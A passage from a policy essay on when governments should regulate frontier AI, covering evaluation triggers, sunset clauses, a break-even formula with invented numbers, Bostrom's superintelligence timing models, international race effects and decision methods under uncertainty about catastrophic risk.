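Governments can also miss a trigger because nobody knows where to set it. Barnett points out that researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, or measure whether it could build a dangerous successor. Governments may learn only afterwards that they have crossed a line. Triggers are therefore more useful for dangers that testers already know how to measure, such as hacking.

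Even a good test settles little if people dispute the result. In August 2026 the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but wouldn't say what was in it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only selected companies were to know the details (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who know the questions can train a model to pass. But if Congress tied a licensing law to a secret test, senators would have to take officials' word for whether a model had passed. An independent panel with access to the test could reduce this problem.

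### Laws that expire

An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends a law on a set date unless a majority of legislators votes to renew it, so ending the law doesn't require a majority for repeal. This makes the law much easier to undo, but companies can't recover the money they have already spent to comply. The clause may also weaken the law while it is in force, since a company that expects an audit requirement to lapse in two years has less reason to hire permanent safety staff.

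Whether the clause is worthwhile depends on how likely legislators are to keep a needless law or let a needed one lapse. The disclosure law in the earlier example cost 0.9 a year to run for ten years. Suppose that an expiry date after two years raises the chance of dropping a needless law from 30 to 90 percent. That saves about 2.2 on average. But if the law is needed, letting it lapse gives up eight years of protection, worth 24 if the harm is spread evenly, and saves only 7.2 in costs. The clause is therefore worth having only if the chance that legislators let a needed law lapse is below about 26 percent.

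For the licensing law, which cost 6 to set up and 0.4 a year to run, that chance would have to be below about 9 percent. The clause helps less there because most of the money has already been spent. Expiry dates therefore suit rules with high running costs better than rules that are expensive to set up.

Renewal can become automatic. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Renewal can also fail for reasons that have little to do with a law's merits. Federal security rules for chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 after one senator blocked a quick vote, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them.

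An AI measure in Massachusetts shows how a renewal might get stuck. In July 2026 the state Senate voted, as part of a large economic development bill, to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such requirement, and negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two since July 30, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, the provision dies with the rest of the bill. A renewal attached to a bill like this could fail because of a disagreement about something unrelated, such as housing.

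The FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend a model requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expires after 90 days unless renewed. The secretary of commerce would make both the original finding and the new one needed for renewal, so automatic renewal is a greater risk than deadlock. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a court's approval or a congressional vote for a second extension.

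### Does preparation cost almost nothing?

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of wasting money, a 5 percent chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the expense many times over. But this reasoning supports almost any expense, so a government can't use it to choose between hiring more testers and securing more data centers. It also assumes that a measure that doesn't help will do no harm. If a new agency had a 5 percent chance of preventing a disaster and an equal chance of causing an equally large loss, its expected benefit would be zero.

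Some critics think such harm is likely because an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials can supervise the agencies, and that reporting duties and whistleblower protections are hard to abuse. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, citing a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

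Supervision may be weaker than its supporters hope. A reader of Bullock's article notes that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president, who can now replace its commissioners. That makes it harder to build a lasting expert staff there. But after a frightening incident, a government without experts may pass a harsh, badly designed law because it has no better option ready. The objection is a good reason to be careful with powers such as switching off chips, but it does little to justify leaving the government without experts.

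Capacity can also be wasted. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that giving agencies more capacity without changing their incentives may produce "better-looking justifications rather than better decisions". He is writing about agencies that use AI in their own work, but a testing institute could have the same problem if ministers cited only the reports they agreed with.

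Information is also of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under such an agreement, an auditor who finds a serious danger can warn the company, but the government gains no power to stop the release.

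Amodei reached a similar conclusion in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He says Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because any stricter law risked missing the real dangers, but that measures that preserve optionality "are not enough" now. He wants mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that failed. He would reserve even stricter measures for AI that threatened humanity as a whole. Amodei therefore accepts the case for preparing first, but thinks governments should now use some of the options that preparation kept open.

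Winter and Bullock agree that preparation may one day stop being enough, but they don't say what evidence would show that it had. Their program is therefore open to the objection that governments can keep preparing instead of deciding. Britain has one of the world's best-funded testing institutes, yet in October its government was still struggling to agree on how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Meanwhile, companies keep publishing models and selling chips, which removes some of the choices that the institute's findings could have informed.

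California could face the same problem. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, calls SB 53 a first step and says the state still needs stronger testing, better incident reports and a response to AI that can fully automate AI research. It also expects the state's early decisions about implementing the law to shape how it manages risks for years. A legislature can make these questions harder to postpone by setting a date for deciding them. For instance, a law that created a testing office could require legislators to vote on whether to let the office block a release within 60 days of its first report.

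## Which irreversibility is greater?

Even a government with good information and strong legal powers has to decide whether to use those powers now. It could restrict frontier AI needlessly or wait too long. To compare these mistakes, it has to consider how large and how likely the loss from each would be, how long it would last and whether anyone could repair it.

| Loss | Size | Likelihood | Duration | Chance of repair |
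|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Everyone alive, and all later generations | Disputed | Forever | None |
| AI helps cause a disaster that humanity survives | Perhaps millions of lives | Disputed, but higher | Years for the economy, forever for the dead | Partial |
| A needless ban becomes permanent | Everything more advanced AI would have brought | Probably low | Until someone lifts it | Good for later generations, none for people who died waiting |
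| A needless strict rule delays AI for some years | The benefits people miss during the delay | High, if governments adopt strict rules | As long as the rule lasts | Repeal ends the delay but doesn't return what people missed |
| A needless disclosure rule | Mostly staff time | High | Until repeal | Good |

Regulating too early and waiting too long can both cost lives, which can't be undone, so irreversibility alone doesn't show which loss is greater. But extinction is different because nobody would be left to recover, while the survivors of any smaller disaster, including a foolish ban, can still change course.

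### A break-even rule

Break-even analysis asks how bad a danger would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard working paper, consider it for AI because standard cost-benefit analysis copes badly with very uncertain effects and near-existential risks. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A government should restrict AI now if

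p × s × [1 − q(1 − e)] × L > c + (1 − p) × k × F.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that AI proves catastrophic | 5% |
| L | Loss if it does | To be found |
| s | Share of that loss the restriction prevents | 50% |
| q | Chance that decisive news arrives during the wait | 60% |
| e | Chance that the government loses control of AI in the meantime | 30% |
| c | Immediate cost of the restriction | 1 |
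| k | Chance that the restriction stays even though it is needless | 20% |
| F | Cost if it stays | 20 |

The left side is the expected benefit of acting now rather than waiting. If AI is dangerous, a restriction today saves s × L. A government that waits can save the same amount only if it learns of the danger and still has control, which happens 60% × 70% = 42% of the time. In the other 58% of cases, only acting now saves s × L. The right side is the immediate cost of the restriction plus the expected cost of being unable to repeal it if it proves needless.

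With these values, the left side is 0.0145 × L and the right side is 1 + 3.8 = 4.8, so L must exceed about 331. If each unit is $1 billion, the restriction is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about $331 billion. California's SB 53 classifies an event as catastrophic at $1 billion in damage. Many events that meet this definition would therefore be too small to justify the restriction.

A lighter measure, such as a disclosure law, has a different threshold. If it cost a hundredth as much and prevented only 5 percent of the loss, it would be worthwhile against a loss of more than about $33 billion.

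### What moves the threshold

The prospect of new information raises the threshold for regulating now a great deal if the government will still have control when the information arrives, and much less if it probably won't.

| Chance of decisive news (q) | L needed if control is safe (e = 0) | L needed if e = 30% | L needed if e = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 274 | 243 | 218 |
| 60% | 480 | 331 | 253 |
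| 90% | 1,920 | 519 | 300 |

If the government were certain to learn the truth and certain to keep control, no loss would be large enough to justify acting early. If waiting could achieve nothing, acting early would still be justified only if L exceeded 192. The risk of losing control is therefore a reason to act early only if the restriction is worth having.

The risk that a needless restriction stays, k, accounts for 3.8 of the 4.8 on the right side. If an expiry clause cuts k from 20 to 2 percent, the right side falls to 1.38 and the threshold loss falls to about 95. Doubling p to 10 percent instead would lower the threshold only to about 159. A supporter of early restriction may therefore gain more by making the rule easy to end than by persuading opponents that AI is twice as dangerous.

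An expiry clause can also let a needed rule lapse, which loses the advantage of acting early. The clause saves 3.42 on average, so when L is 331 it is worth having unless a needed rule would lapse more than 71 percent of the time. When L is 10,000, that threshold falls to about 2.4 percent. People who fear a large but limited disaster should therefore usually welcome expiry dates, though anyone who fears extinction has good reason to distrust them.

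### What the rule leaves out

A restriction costs people something even when AI is dangerous, and the rule includes only c in that case. Suppose a needed restriction costs a further 20, whether it begins now or later. A government that acts now pays this in every dangerous case, while one that waits pays it in only 42 percent of them, so L must exceed 371 to justify acting now. But legislators who wait may write the law in a panic, which could make it more costly. If the late restriction cost 60 instead of 20, the threshold would drop to 313.

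The rule also assumes that a restriction doesn't slow learning, but a training ban could, which would raise k. It allows only two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, so it ignores false alarms that might lead a government that waits to impose a needless restriction anyway.

The example also leaves out how foreign rivals would respond to a restriction at home, which it assumes would prevent half the loss.

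### If extinction is the only loss beyond repair

Some people think avoiding extinction should come before everything else. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly kill everyone. If p is 95 percent and the other values stay the same, L needs to exceed only about 4.4. Anyone who shares their estimate has little reason to argue about expiry clauses.

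Others think the danger is much less likely but count everyone who might live in the future, which makes L so large that even a small p is enough. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction.

A stronger version treats extinction as an infinite loss, which outweighs any finite benefit however unlikely extinction is. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles AI policy, because powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. Restricting AI could therefore raise the risk of extinction as well as lower it. The choice depends on whether a restriction lowers the total risk, and treating the loss as infinite doesn't help determine that.

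So this position depends on s as well as L. If s is zero, the product of the two is zero however large the loss, and s is hard to estimate. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American experts to identify the most promising of such measures, and they describe the measures' effectiveness as uncertain.

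### Lives and growth lost by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most such deaths. He considers only people who are alive now. He takes their average remaining life as 40 years and supposes that safe superintelligence would give everyone the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. That would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone, and the alternative is never to launch it, then a launch lengthens the average life when

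(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add and how much people value later years. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. If people discount future years of life at 3 percent a year, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit falls to 44 percent even with the full 1,400 years. Bostrom also notes that x can stand for the fraction of people who die. In that case, under the model, a launch would be justified even if it were certain to kill 96 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Few people would accept that, which suggests that average life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximize.

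Governments are also more likely to delay superintelligence than to give it up forever. In Bostrom's simplest model of delay, safety research lowers the risk by the same proportion every year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5 percent), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07 percent), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. His formula gives these waiting times:

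| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

When the risk is 50 percent, it is worth waiting longest if safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly improves, waiting barely reduces the risk, and people die in the meantime.

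The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average remaining lifespan, but actual death rates are low for the young and high for the old. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point, which is a lower threshold than the one in Bostrom's table.

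The break-even rule can use lives instead of money. Assume that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once, which favors speed. A restriction that delays it by a year then leads to 62 million deaths. If the restriction is needless, it has a 20 percent chance of lasting ten more years, which would lead to another 620 million. The expected toll is about 180 million deaths. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, acting early saves about 119 million lives on average, so the government should wait. If an expiry clause cuts the chance of a longer delay, k, to 2 percent, the expected toll falls to 74 million and the government should restrict AI now. It should also do so without the clause if it counts at least 4.2 billion future people whom extinction would prevent from being born.

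In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research progresses fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then usually pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully. A government that followed this advice would wait until that point to impose restrictions. But it would have to trust developers to hold the finished system safely, and Barnett thinks that merely training a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse.

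Bostrom also argues that a pause could backfire. If governments pause too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more, and governments would lose the option to restrict. A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water for another minute. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, even though the old and sick would not.

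Lost growth is also permanent. If AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 3 percent a year and a rule delays this by one year, output will be about 1 percent lower in every later year than without the rule. A Cato Institute paper argues for restraint in state and local AI rules because of such opportunity costs, including innovations that never appear. These losses are limited, but L may not be. In Bostrom's summary of a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, how long people should run a growth-boosting AI that might kill everyone depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops making them better off. Someone who already lives comfortably gains little from doubling her income and has a great deal to lose.

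### If restraint hands the lead to others

Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would lower the long-term risk of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Continued research there lowers s in the break-even rule. If rivals would cause half of the harm that a restriction prevents at home, s drops from 50 to 25 percent and L must exceed 662. If their AI is more dangerous and the restriction speeds it up, s could reach zero or become negative. No loss would then be large enough to justify acting alone, and if s is negative, a larger L makes the restriction worse.

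Falling behind might also be permanent, if whoever builds the most powerful AI first can keep others from catching up. Suppose a restriction has a 2 percent chance of giving a rival a lasting lead, which would mean a loss of 100. This adds 2 to the right side of the rule and raises the threshold from 331 to 469.

The argument that restricting AI would give rivals a lead depends on three premises, each open to dispute. First, the restriction must slow the country's AI development, which a disclosure rule hardly does. Second, rivals must not slow down too. Third, rivals must be able to control what they build, because a government that loses control of its own AI gains no usable lead. The same race can therefore lead someone who fears foreign domination to oppose a restriction and someone who fears uncontrollable AI to support it.

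An international agreement would avoid some of this problem, but Bostrom warns that a tightly enforced one could become a permanent ban, since developers would have nowhere else to go. Loose enforcement would leave the work to the least cooperative countries. A strict treaty raises both s and k in the rule. If it raised s to 80 percent and k to 50 percent, L would have to exceed about 453, compared with 662 for a country acting alone. The threshold is lower even though the treaty is much more likely to outlast its purpose.

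Bostrom sees fewer drawbacks in a pause by the leading developer, which ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leader is only a few months ahead, so the pause would be short. Bostrom also suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers were idle.

### If society can correct ordinary harms

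Many harms from AI are neither fatal nor permanent. A company can retrain a biased hiring system and compensate the people it rejected. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that legal liability after the fact works better than advance restrictions in most of the scenarios he models. The best approach depends on the size of the potential harm relative to the technology's benefits.

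Suppose courts and agencies could repair 80 percent of the damage from a bad AI system. Only the remaining 20 percent would count toward L, so the total damage would have to exceed about 1,655 to justify the restriction in the example. This supports Rinehart's case for waiting when the harms are familiar.

The premise is that someone can identify the harm, trace it to a company and make the company pay. That premise can fail even when the harm is far smaller than extinction. A company can't pay more than it owns, and the implant maker Vitek went bankrupt before its patients could recover their losses. An attack that used an anonymous copy of an open-weight model might leave nobody to sue.

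### What US guidance says about real options

American agencies analyze the costs and benefits of proposed rules under a White House document called Circular A-4. In an April 2023 draft revision, the Office of Management and Budget suggested that real options analysis could be useful for some rules, such as those on exhaustible resources or endangered species. According to the draft, regulation can itself preserve option value by protecting a resource whose future uses are unknown, and delay may be especially costly when a rule prevents irreversible harm. An agency could therefore have used the method to support early regulation as well as to postpone it.

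The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* argues that agencies should use the method much more widely, because rules themselves are hard to reverse. It cites Deloitte's estimate that 67.4 percent of US regulations have never been updated. Agencies may leave a rule alone because it still works, so this doesn't mean k is 67 percent.

The center also cites the legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, who argues that uncertainty can be a reason to try a rule when the agency can repeal it. Suppose one rule is sure to bring a benefit of 2, while another has equal chances of bringing a benefit of 10 or a loss of 8. The second rule is worth 1 on average. But if the agency can repeal it early enough to limit the loss to 2, it is worth 4 on average, and the agency should choose it.

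The Office of Management and Budget issued the final version of the revision in November 2023, but rescinded it in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 circular, as Dudley recounts.

Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be near-existential, but they also take a real options approach, treating regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. This requires officials to monitor a rule's effects and be willing to reopen it. If they are unwilling to reopen it, k rises and the cautious rule loses much of its appeal.

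### When nobody can defend the probabilities

Estimates of p run from almost zero to near certainty, and no data can settle the question. A government can still use the break-even rule to calculate how large p would have to be to justify a restriction. In the original example, if L is 1,000, a restriction is worthwhile when p is above 1.7 percent, so two senators who put p at 5 and 50 percent can agree on the policy without settling their dispute. If L is only 100, p has to be above about 15 percent, and only the second senator's estimate justifies a restriction.

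In some disagreements, the estimates will fall on both sides of the line. Suggested guidance for agencies published by Legal Planet (2022) mentions several methods for such cases, including α-maxmin, robust decision making and safe minimum standards. A safe minimum standard protects something irreplaceable unless the cost of doing so is unacceptably high. To illustrate the other two methods, suppose L is 400, the other values are as before, and p is known only to lie between 1 and 10 percent.

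| Policy | Expected loss if p is 1% | Expected loss if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| Restrict now (k = 20%) | 7.0 | 24.6 |
| Restrict now with an expiry clause (k = 2%) | 3.4 | 21.4 |

Under α-maxmin, a decision-maker gives weight α to each policy's worst case and the remaining weight to its best case. She should choose the ordinary restriction over waiting if α is above about 35 percent. With this method, she doesn't need a probability she can't defend. She still has to defend her choice of α, but she can at least present it as a judgment about caution rather than a forecast.

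Robust decision making means choosing a policy that does acceptably across the whole range. The restriction with an expiry clause does almost as well as waiting if p is low, and much better if p is high. Even with a one-in-four chance that legislators would let a needed rule lapse, its expected losses would be only 3.7 if p is low and 24.3 if p is high. The method gives a clear answer here because one option does well in both cases. It can't help much when every effective restriction is expensive and hard to end.

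Winter and Bullock think rough heuristics may be the best anyone can do. They prefer to start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, rather than presume that change is harmful until someone proves otherwise. Their heuristic is sensible for most technologies, but we can't use history to test it on the most important case, a technology that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to record the result. However, a government that strictly applied the presumption of harm would have to forbid AI that could prevent other disasters.

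Legislators can settle part of this question in advance. Under the guidance that Legal Planet published, agencies should follow any direction in the statute about uncertainty, such as a requirement for an adequate margin of safety. An AI law could similarly specify how much evidence officials need to restrict a model, and how much would require them to lift the restriction.
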